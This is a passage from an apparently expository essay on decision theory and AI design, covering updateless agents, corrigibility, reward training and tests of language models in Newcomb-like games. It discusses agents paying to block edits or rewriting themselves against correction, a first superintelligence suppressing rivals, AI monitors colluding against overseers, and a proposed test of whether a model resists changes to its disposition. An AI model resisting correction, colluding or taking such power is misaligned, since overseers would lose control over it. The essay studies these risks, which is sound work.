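That works if her awareness becomes complete, but an adversary can choose which possibilities to mention. Suppose Alice divides her prior evenly among the kinds of predictor she can think of, and knows of eleven normal kinds and one crazy kind. Then *c* is 1/12, or about 8 percent, and she dares. If a normal predictor describes a second crazy kind to her, *c* rises to 2/13, or about 15 percent, and she swerves, even though he may have told her nothing false. A better principle than even division would be harder to manipulate, so how vulnerable she is depends on how she sets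 her priors.

Kokotajlo conceded that a reconstructed prior may be harder to influence than ordinary beliefs. If Alice has already considered a kind of behavior, seeing it again doesn't change her prior, so the same trick won't work twice. He wanted a detailed account of how much of the problem this removes.

### One coin and endless payments

Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, argues for a broader kind of open-mindedness, in which an agent may also revise the weights of possibilities it already knew about. He begins with counterfactual mugging on a fair coin, with the original $100 price and $10,000 reward. The agent loses the toss and pays. A week later Omega comes back with the same offer, based on the same toss, and says she will return every week forever.

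Under the agent's prior, a policy of paying is worth an average of $4,950 a week, in the hundredth week as much as in the first, so an updateless agent never stops paying. By the hundredth week it has paid $10,000 because of a single coin flip. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by then, and suggests that those who don't should imagine Omega using one digit of pi every week.

Several commenters on Demski's post were happy to keep paying. One saw no difference between this and a single mugging with a recurring payment. Another calculated that the bet stays attractive over a remaining lifetime, since weekly visits for 50 years give the agent an even chance of losing $260,000 or gaining $26 million. Demski conceded that the example conveys the intuition only to people who already have it.

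### Lizard World

He considers another example more persuasive. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50 percent chance that it will be in Lizard World rather than on Earth. The lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. On Earth, being willing to pay Omega once is worth $4,950, so if the lizards' reward is larger than that, the agent refuses to pay. It still refuses after a lifetime on Earth without seeing a lizard. An agent that updated could dismiss the lizards as soon as it knew where it was.

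A 50 percent chance of lizards is absurd, but a tiny chance has the same effect if the reward is big enough. At one in a million, a reward of about $5 billion would be enough. Demski points out that an agent needs a broad prior to learn what sort of world it is in, and that a broad prior contains many strange worlds. People who say that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging assume that the agent's prior matches the description of the problem and contains nothing else that bears on the choice. He finds the second assumption implausible for any agent that had to learn about its surroundings.

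One commenter asked whether this problem is specific to UDT, since an agent that updates might also believe in a god who will reward it after death for never eating apples. Demski thinks an updateless agent faces both that problem and the one with the lizards. Another commenter noted that worlds rewarding some behavior might be balanced by worlds punishing it. Demski admitted that he had overstated the case, but he doubts that everything cancels out and expects that, with a broad prior, imaginary alternatives will in many situations influence the agent more than what it knows about its actual world.

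### Updating after a delay

Demski's simplest remedy is a condition he calls Eventual Learning. Let P*ₜ* be the beliefs the agent would have at time *t* if it updated on everything it had observed. At time *t*, the agent follows UDT with P*f*(*t*) as its prior, where *f*(*t*) is an earlier time that advances without limit as *t* increases. The agent is therefore updateless about recent observations but eventually updates on each of them.

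Suppose, for example, that *f*(*t*) is half of *t*, and that Omega first reports the coin's result in week 20. The agent pays from week 20 to week 39, for a total of $2,000. It stops in week 40, when its prior first includes the report. Had the coin landed the other way, it would have received $200,000. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the agent would pay every time, because its prior would never include that week's toss. And once its prior includes enough evidence that it lives on Earth, it stops taking lizards into account.

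Demski uses Eventual Learning to show how easily UDT can fail to learn, but he doesn't endorse it as a requirement of rationality. He also sketches a different compromise, in which the agent's possible worlds bargain with each other over its policy. Say the agent has $500, Omega will ask for $100 five times, and the agent maximizes the product of its final wealth in the two outcomes of the toss. It pays twice, which leaves it with $300 in one outcome and $20,500 in the other, a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times gives 6.1 million, and paying every time gives zero. But the world that pays gets nothing in return and has no reason to bargain, so Demski has to imagine the payments as part of some larger deal.

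All such departures from UDT leave the agent with a motive to rewrite itself. At week 10, the agent in the example would like to bind itself to keep paying after week 40. Demski raises this objection through an imaginary critic and answers that nobody had proved that UDT avoids self-modification either. That answer is weaker now, because Demski and colleagues sketched such proofs seven months later. But those proofs don't support the prior. The lizards care only about the agent's policy, so they satisfy the theorem's fairness condition, and an updateless agent obsessed with lizards has no motive to become open-minded.

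### Deferring to better-informed judgment

Demski's main argument is about which prior an updateless agent should use. If programmers knew exactly what humans value and could build an updateless AI system to pursue it, with only the prior left to choose, they would want to use their own. A broader prior would make the system sacrifice things the programmers care about for the sake of worlds they don't believe in, and a better-informed one might rule out bargains they would endorse.

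However, the programmers can't write down their own prior. Suppose they have narrowed it to two candidates and the system will be able to work out which one is theirs, but acting on an even mixture of the two would be catastrophic by the standards of the right one. The programmers would surely want the system to find the right prior and act on it. Demski says that people are in the same position as this system, because they are still working out which prior they endorse. An agent that fixed its current best guess forever would fail to do what the programmers want their system to do.

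His imaginary critic replies that UDT already allows for this. An agent can expect its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones without knowing what they will be, and can adopt a policy of acting on them. Demski objects that the present agent may be too limited to plan for everything its later self could believe, which is much the same difficulty that Garrabrant found with proofs.

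A commenter on Demski's post supported the critic's point with an example involving two envelopes. One contains $100, the other costs $10,000 to open, and a long computation shows which is which. An ordinary updateless agent doesn't seem to need a new prior to handle this case. If it has time, it does the computation and opens the envelope containing $100. Otherwise, it opens neither.

Demski answered with an example about values. An agent gives even odds to two hypotheses, that rainbows are valuable and that puppies are. It can fill its world with either, and will see evidence of which hypothesis is true. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are valuable, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. In the ordinary version of the hypotheses, only what happens in the actual world counts. In what Demski calls the "nosy neighbor" version, what the agent would make in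 the world where the other hypothesis is true counts just as much.

| Policy | Ordinary hypotheses | Nosy neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever the evidence favors | 95 | 95 |

The agent follows the evidence when its hypotheses are ordinary, as the commenter expected, but when they are nosy it makes rainbows even after learning that puppies are what matters. Demski thinks the same thing can happen when an agent tries to learn the correct prior. Lizard World is an example, since what happens there depends on what the agent does on Earth.

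The envelope example shows that UDT can learn which prior is right when no hypothesis interferes in the others' worlds. Demski's reply shows that it may fail when some do, and he says such hypotheses are hard to exclude from a broad prior. Someone who sees these hypotheses as legitimate offers, like Omega's, will not think the prior needs correcting.

### What makes a new prior the right one?

Both proposals need a standard for the prior that an agent should have had. Accuracy can't be that standard, because the most accurate probability for a coin that has landed heads is 1, and an agent with that prior would never pay Omega. Demski suggests counting a toss as fair if it fits naturally into a sequence of tosses that come out about half heads, with no other pattern that the agent could exploit. He accepts that this goes beyond treating probabilities as purely personal opinions.

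A popular rule for awareness growth is *reverse Bayesianism*, under which the agent keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the incompatible possibilities it already knew about. If Alice had given 60 percent to one normal kind of predictor and 40 percent to another, and now gives crazy predictors 10 percent, the old figures shrink to 54 and 36. The rule does not determine the 10 percent itself, which decides whether she swerves. Macé and colleagues also cite arguments by Mahtani and by Steele and Stefánsson that even the ratios should sometimes change, because a new possibility can bear on how the old ones compare. For example, if Alice learned that crazy predictors exist only in one town, she might also revise her opinion of the other predictors from that town.

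More general principles favor simple or natural hypotheses, but applying them to everything an agent can conceive of will often take too much computation. Macé and colleagues leave the choice of principle open, and think there may be no good principles for logical priors.

Hindsight is also hard to exclude. Alice first thinks of crazy predictors just after one has apparently dared in front of her, and she has to decide what she would have thought of them beforehand. If the sight makes them seem more likely, she is partly updating, and normal predictors can exploit that as they would exploit any agent that updates. Kokotajlo found the idea of a reconstructed prior "fishy" because it assumes that an agent can remove everything it has learned by observation and keep everything it has learned by reasoning, and he doubted that the two separate so neatly. An agent may also think of a mathematical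 claim and see its proof at the same moment. Defenders reply, correctly, that every theory that relies on logical priors has that difficulty, but this doesn't determine which prior probability the agent should use.

### Which errors can an agent correct?

Some errors can be corrected by only one of the two proposals. The table also includes a rule that Macé and colleagues want to develop but have not worked out. It would let an agent reset its prior when it discovers a better principle for setting priors.

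| Error in the prior | New prior on awareness growth | New prior on finding a better principle | Updating after a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice never thought of crazy predictors | Can correct it | No, unless the principle brings them to mind | No, because updating can't add a possibility |
| She knew of them but gave them 1 percent on a bad principle | Not by itself | Can correct it | Yes, if she meets enough predictors |
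| An agent sensibly gave a coin 0.95 for heads, and a million flips then came out even | No | No | Yes |

The second row has a loophole. An agent whose awareness grows resets its entire prior by its current standards, so learning of some unrelated possibility could lead Alice to correct the 1 percent as well, if she had already found a better principle. Otherwise, she would derive the same figure again.

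Only delayed updating corrects the third error, but it also weakens the agent's strategic position the most. An opponent who dares every week only has to keep going until the delay ends, when the agent starts treating his daring as a fact and swerves. Shortening the delay corrects errors sooner but also makes the agent easier to outlast.

Martín Soto concludes that open-mindedness does not escape the trade-off between learning and commitment. He sees it as a way for an agent to pick partial commitments that look good by its present beliefs, so the agent still relies on a prior to choose the rule for revising its prior. A commenter on Demski's post argued similarly that no general test separates safe revisions from unsafe ones, since somebody could punish an agent for revising its beliefs about which prior it endorses. Demski was willing to assume that nobody does, and thought an agent could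 pay Omega some of the time to keep part of the benefit of each approach. The commenter replied that the agent must still choose one approach or the other on each occasion.

An agent may also come to prefer a closed mind. Macé and colleagues expect this only if revising takes too much computation, if the agent fears arriving at beliefs or preferences it now rejects, or if others treat closed-minded agents better, perhaps because a fixed policy is easier to simulate and so makes a more effective threat. An agent that closes its mind for one of these reasons keeps whatever errors its prior contains at that moment.

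## Can designers change or leave open an AI system's decision theory?

Somebody else might still remove the errors that a closed-minded agent keeps, or talk the agent out of them. In general, an agent's decision theory could change by three routes:

- *Calculated advantage.* The agent works out, using its present theory, that it would do better with a different one, and installs it.
- *Outside correction.* Somebody else edits or retrains the agent, whether or not it would have chosen the change.
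- *Persuasion.* The agent accepts an argument that its theory is mistaken, and switches for that reason.

The derivation of Son-of-CDT and the stability theorems for updateless agents cover only whether an agent would calculate that changing its decision theory is to its advantage. They don't establish whether an engineer can alter the agent's theory or whether an argument can persuade it to adopt a different one.

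An agent can be persuaded that another decision theory is correct and still calculate that it would lose by adopting it. Suppose a program always performs the act that CDT recommends, and somebody convinces it that EDT is the correct theory of rational choice. It still picks its acts by their causal effects, including the act of rewriting itself to follow EDT. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem scanned it an hour ago, the rewrite would cost it $1,000, so it keeps following CDT even though it now believes that this is irrational. An argument can change what such a program does only if its designers have connected its beliefs about decision theory to the procedure that picks its acts.

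People seem to be easier to predict once they have settled on a way of making decisions. Nate Soares observes that someone still wavering over Newcomb's problem decides in a messy way that depends on their personality and the arguments they have just heard. He says that he settled on a simple procedure long ago, and that a predictor who knew it could forecast his choice without knowing much else about him.

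### Agents that are unsure which theory is right

An agent that doubts its decision theory may rewrite itself in cases where a convinced agent would not. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed treating uncertainty about decision theories much like uncertainty about anything else. The agent would weight each theory's verdict by its confidence in that theory and by how much is at stake according to that theory.

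Take Newcomb's problem with a scan an hour before the agent can rewrite itself. Installing a one-boxing procedure then loses $1,000 according to CDT and gains $979,000 according to EDT. If the agent's credence in EDT is *e*, and the rest is in CDT, the rewrite is worth

979,000*e* − 1,000(1 − *e*)

dollars, which is positive if *e* is above 1/980. An agent that is 99 percent sure of CDT values the rewrite at $8,800 and goes ahead. By the same method, an agent would accept the patch against Retro Blackmail if it gave a credence of more than one in three to a theory on which its original code must decide as it does.

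The method tends to favor whichever theory implies higher stakes. MacAskill and several colleagues have argued that for an altruistic agent this will often be EDT, because if many similar agents exist, EDT treats the agent's choice as evidence about what all of them do, while CDT considers only what the agent itself causes. A critic can object that a theory shouldn't gain influence just because it implies higher stakes. The original problem also recurs at the level of the method, since an agent that always weights theories this way is following a fixed rule, which it might also doubt.

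Uncertainty about which decision theory is right doesn't always give an agent reason to rewrite itself. One of Soares's readers imagines a predictor who can calculate what CDT and its rivals would each recommend, but can't foresee which theory an undecided agent will adopt. Her prediction is then unrelated to the agent's choice of theory, so the agent gains nothing by becoming a one-boxer. The reader concludes that undecided agents, like CDT agents, might turn themselves into agents that still depend on their own history.

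### Should designers settle the question first?

Soares and Fallenstein argue that designers need to understand decision theory before they build very capable systems, because testing will not reveal enough. They cite a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to design an oscillating circuit. On real hardware, it turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers, which nobody had thought to test for. Decision theories are especially hard to test because they agree about most everyday choices, so even a long record of correct choices might not show which theory a system follows.

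Yudkowsky adds that decision theory has several fixed points, or stable theories, and that CDT leads to Son-of-CDT rather than FDT. So a system that becomes more capable won't necessarily adopt the decision theory its designers wanted, just as it won't necessarily adopt the goals they wanted.

Yudkowsky uses the Ultimatum Game to show what a causal agent can lose. One player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the second player follows logical decision theory and predictably refuses anything under $9.99. A causal agent making the offer treats those refusals as fixed, so it offers $9.99 and keeps a cent. Yudkowsky thinks its successors would do no better. The causal agent sees no connection between the successor it builds and the other player's demand, so it builds one that also gives in.

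In a 2018 argument with Yudkowsky, Michael Cohen put the chance of a good outcome from an aligned, superintelligent causal decision theorist above 99 percent. He reasoned that the first such system would secure its position and prevent anyone from building a rival that could exploit it. A less powerful first system would also have to prevent dangerous rivals for the outcome to count as a success, and he argued that once the system could do that, a better decision theory would add nothing. He concluded that researchers should work on other AI safety problems.

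Cohen also doubted that the Ultimatum player could identify which agents to bully. Humans who reasoned causally may have helped create every AI system, so "descended from a causal agent" might cover all of them. Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is an algorithm as well defined as CDT. Linda Linsefors pointed out that the bully also needs to know the successor's history, which the successor might be able to hide.

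Cohen's figure is a personal estimate, and it depends on one system getting far ahead of the others. If several capable systems appear around the same time, they will have to bargain with each other. His argument also leaves out agents too far away for any system to suppress, although these matter only if it is a mistake to ignore them, as CDT does.

Yudkowsky concedes that designers could plausibly use causal decision theory for a first system with a limited task, as long as the system considered only things near it in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every field, and couldn't freely modify itself. But he thinks they would still need to understand the better theory to know which restrictions to impose.

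Designers who settle the question early need not choose the theory that cooperates most. MacDermott and colleagues note that several safety proposals use AI agents to police each other and rely on them not to cooperate. Agents that expect similar agents to choose as they do might collude against their overseers, so a system that defects against its own copy could be safer in this role.

### Leaving the choice to the system

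Designers who can't settle the question might leave it to the system. Soares and Fallenstein consider having the system work out what theory humans would have wanted given more time to think, instead of using its own judgment. They object that the designers would first have to trust the system to make that decision, and they doubt that anyone understands decision theory well enough even for this.

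How serious the objection is depends on what the inquiry involves. Much of it would be reading, checking arguments and predicting what people would say on reflection. The theories seldom differ on how to do these things, so the system might only need a theory good enough for research.

The disagreements matter more if others try to take advantage of the system while it is thinking. Wei Dai, who wants AI systems to do philosophy well enough to solve decision theory themselves, thinks they might make subtle mistakes that let this happen. For example, a system might simulate another agent for too long, which would give that agent a reason to commit to accepting only a deal in its own favor.

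The system's current decision theory also affects what it does with its answer. Suppose a causal agent that cares only about money concludes that humans would endorse FDT. Like the program that was convinced of EDT, it still acts on CDT, so it reports its conclusion accurately but installs Son-of-CDT. For delegation to work, the designers would have to make adopting the endorsed theory one of the system's goals, or keep the power to install that theory themselves.

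In 2012 Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He argued that philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows what procedure would produce the right answer, and that people who had such a procedure could probably find the answer themselves with little computing power. He compared the idea to a program that needs a thousand years of processor time to solve the problem of free will. Dai has argued the opposite. People sometimes make progress in philosophy without a procedure they could write down, which supports Dai somewhat but doesn't give designers a way to check a system's answer.

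Designers can't leave some questions for the system to settle. Soares and Fallenstein point out that designers of even a provisional causal agent must specify which part of the machine counts as its action and how to handle the risk that too much computation will overheat its processor.

### Corrigibility as trust

A system is corrigible if it lets people correct it. Demski and colleagues describe this as trusting those people, in the sense in which an updateless agent trusts its later self. A corrigible system therefore has no wish to interfere when someone comes to change it or shut it down. In symbols, for every way *i* of influencing the person,

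E[U | leave the person alone] ≥ E[U | influence the person by *i*].

This rules out encouraging an edit as well as resisting it. Suppose engineers want to make a causal agent take one box even when the scan was early. The agent expects the edit to cost it $1,000, so it would pay up to that amount to stop them. If the engineers promise $1,000 in compensation, the agent becomes indifferent and leaves them alone. If they promise $1,500, it has a reason to talk them into making the edit.

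An agent can more easily trust its engineers on matters of fact. If it thinks they know the local roads better than it does, it will welcome a correction to its map. But the causal agent and its engineers agree on all the facts about the boxes, so their expertise gives it no reason to accept the edit. It would need some doubt about its own theory and some confidence in their judgment about which theory is right, though with these stakes a very small amount of each would be enough. Otherwise, the designers have to make the agent value being corrected for its own sake, or compensate it exactly.

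The system must also remain corrigible. An agent that accepts correction today might build a successor that doesn't, or remove the safeguard from its own code. Demski and colleagues think a desirable property will rarely persist on its own, because the argument that it persists depends on other properties of the agent, which must persist too.

### What reward training selects

Designers rarely write a decision theory into a system. Most modern systems learn their behavior through training, which can favor a theory that nobody chose. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines programs that keep a running estimate of the reward from each act and mostly pick the act with the highest estimate.

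In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability *x* with which the program takes one box, and she fills the opaque box with that probability. The prize in the opaque box is worth 10 and the sure prize is worth 5. On average, taking one box brings 10*x* and taking both brings 10*x* + 5. The policy as a whole brings

*x* × 10*x* + (1 − *x*)(10*x* + 5) = 5 + 5*x*.

The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10. But at any value of *x*, the program earns 5 more when it takes both. It therefore learns to take both every time, and its average reward falls to 5.

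Bell and colleagues prove that if a program that learns by experimenting makes estimates that are accurate in the long run, and it increasingly picks the act that looks best, it can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy. Under such a policy, every act the program takes is the best one available, given that it follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. A program that stops experimenting too soon can keep taking one box, because it never learns what taking both would bring. In some other problems, a program may never settle on any policy.

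They think self-driving cars already face a mild form of this problem. If a car drives cautiously on some days and aggressively on others, and other drivers can't tell which day it is, comparing the results may favor caution. But once drivers know that a type of car is always cautious, they may cut it off more often. The daily comparison leaves out this effect because it holds the car's reputation fixed, much as CDT holds the forecast fixed.

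The result depends on what the predictor can foresee. If the predictor instead forecasts each individual choice with 99 percent accuracy, the program will earn far more on average by taking one box, and it will learn to do so. The same learning algorithm therefore behaves like CDT against one predictor and like EDT against another.

An agent's choices can depend on the decision theory used to reward it as well as on its own. Oesterheld (2019) examines an agent that tries to maximize its score from an overseer, a person or program that bases the score on expected utility. Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem, and the overseer sees only which boxes it takes and scores that choice by CDT. Taking both boxes then earns the higher score, so even an evidential agent takes both. If the overseer instead waits until the boxes are open and scores the agent by the money it receives, the agent's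 own theory determines its choice. In the first case, designers could change how the agent acts by changing only the overseer.

### Identifying a theory from outside

Designers need to know which decision theory a system has before they can correct it. MacDermott and colleagues show how differences between decision theories can be described with *mechanised causal graphs*. An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has nodes for the agent's act, the prediction and the payoff, with arrows showing what influences what. A mechanised graph adds a second node for each of these, representing whatever determines it. The node added for the act is the agent's policy, and an arrow runs from it to the node added for the prediction, because the predictor responds to how the agent makes choices.

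Decision theories differ in which node they consider changing, and how. EDT and CDT consider the act, as news or as an intervention, and take the agent's observations into account. Three other theories consider the policy π and leave the observations out:

- Updateless EDT treats the policy as news and maximizes E[U | π].
- Updateless CDT intervenes on the policy and maximizes E[U | do(π)].
- FDT uses the same formula as updateless CDT, but in a graph where changing the policy also changes everything that runs the same algorithm.

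A sixth theory intervenes on the act in the same kind of graph as FDT uses, but it updates on observations. MacDermott and colleagues compare all six theories in three problems. In the second problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one if she expects the agent to take only that box when it sees that the box is full.

| Theory | Newcomb | Newcomb, both boxes transparent | Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin |
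|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An examiner can rule out several theories by giving a system these problems, but can't distinguish between theories whose rows are identical, and there are two such pairs. The Evidential Blackmail problem should distinguish EDT from FDT with updating. MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless EDT and FDT differ only in problems that philosophers consider poorly defined, and that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT when studying the incentives of trained systems.

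Son-of-CDT would be harder to detect, because it answers like FDT if the scan or copying happened after the agent rewrote itself and like CDT if it happened before. An examiner who leaves out the dates could mistake it for either theory, so she has to pose each problem twice, once with an early scan or copying and once with a late one.

The graphs also show what designers would have to supply for each theory. An evidential agent can learn what it needs by observing how similar agents fared. A causal agent needs the results of experiments that assign acts at random, in a way no predictor could foresee. An FDT agent needs to know what would happen if its algorithm gave a different output everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain how to find this out, even in principle, so designers who chose FDT would not know exactly what to build.

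### Tests on language models

Language models are the systems that researchers have tested most directly. *A Dataset of Questions on Decision-Theoretic Reasoning in Newcomb-like Problems* (Oesterheld et al., 2024) includes questions whose answers every decision theorist would accept, such as what a given theory recommends, and questions that ask for the model's own view where theorists disagree. Models from different companies varied widely in their views, and those that did better on the uncontested questions tended to favor EDT. Each model's views were also fairly consistent across different types of question. The results for particular models are now out of date, and they cover only what models said about problems described to them.

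*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) comes closer to testing behavior. Models played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with ten samples for each decision. Without further information, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The experimenters then told the models how similar their opponent was to them. The effect varied drastically between models, but some switched to full cooperation once the similarity score reached a threshold between 60 and 80 percent.

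A causal agent would defect at any level of similarity, while an evidential agent would switch to cooperating once a match became likely enough. With the payoffs used earlier for the game between copies, it would switch at 75 percent if the score gave the chance of matching moves. So we would expect evidential reasoning to produce the sharp switch. The models' behavior also fitted the formal theory more closely with more reasoning effort.

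A model might instead cooperate because it has learned from human writing that people should help those who resemble them, or because it guesses that the experimenters mentioned similarity for a reason. The experimenters also analyzed the models' written reasoning, but a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice. The samples are also small. A model with a 10 percent chance of cooperating each time would defect in all ten samples about 35 percent of the time.

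Other experiments show how much the setting matters. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models from seven companies in 38 games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for ten rounds, Anthropic's models cooperated 69 to 72 percent of the time, while Google's ranged from 8 to 57 percent. These rates are weak evidence about a model's decision theory, because a causal agent can also cooperate in a repeated game if it expects defection to provoke retaliation. The last round provides stronger evidence because no retaliation can follow. Some models defected only near the end and others cooperated throughout, but a model that cooperates in the last round might just value cooperation.

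It is also unclear how training shifts a model's decision theory. Differences between companies' models suggest that training affects cooperation, but those models differ in many other ways too. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length often drifted toward free-riding in games where each player could contribute to a common fund. More reasoning seems to have reduced cooperation in those games, while in the similarity experiment it brought models closer to a theory that sometimes recommends cooperating. A controlled test would train copies of one model on arguments or rewards that favor different theories, then give all the copies new problems.

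Language models may be easier to persuade than the program that believed in EDT but kept following CDT, because an argument in a model's prompt can influence its next choice. But this doesn't change the model's weights, and unless the system has memory, the next conversation starts without the argument. A designer who wants the change to last has to retrain the model or repeat the argument in every conversation.

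No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model would try to preserve its decision theory. An experimenter could let a model choose the instructions or training data for its successor, and tell it that the successor will play Newcomb's problem against a predictor who has studied either the original model or the successor. A model that reasoned causally would choose a one-boxing successor only if the predictor had studied the successor, while one that reasoned evidentially would do so in both cases. The experimenter could then tell the model that she would install the opposite disposition, and see whether it accepted this, argued against it or tried to prevent it.
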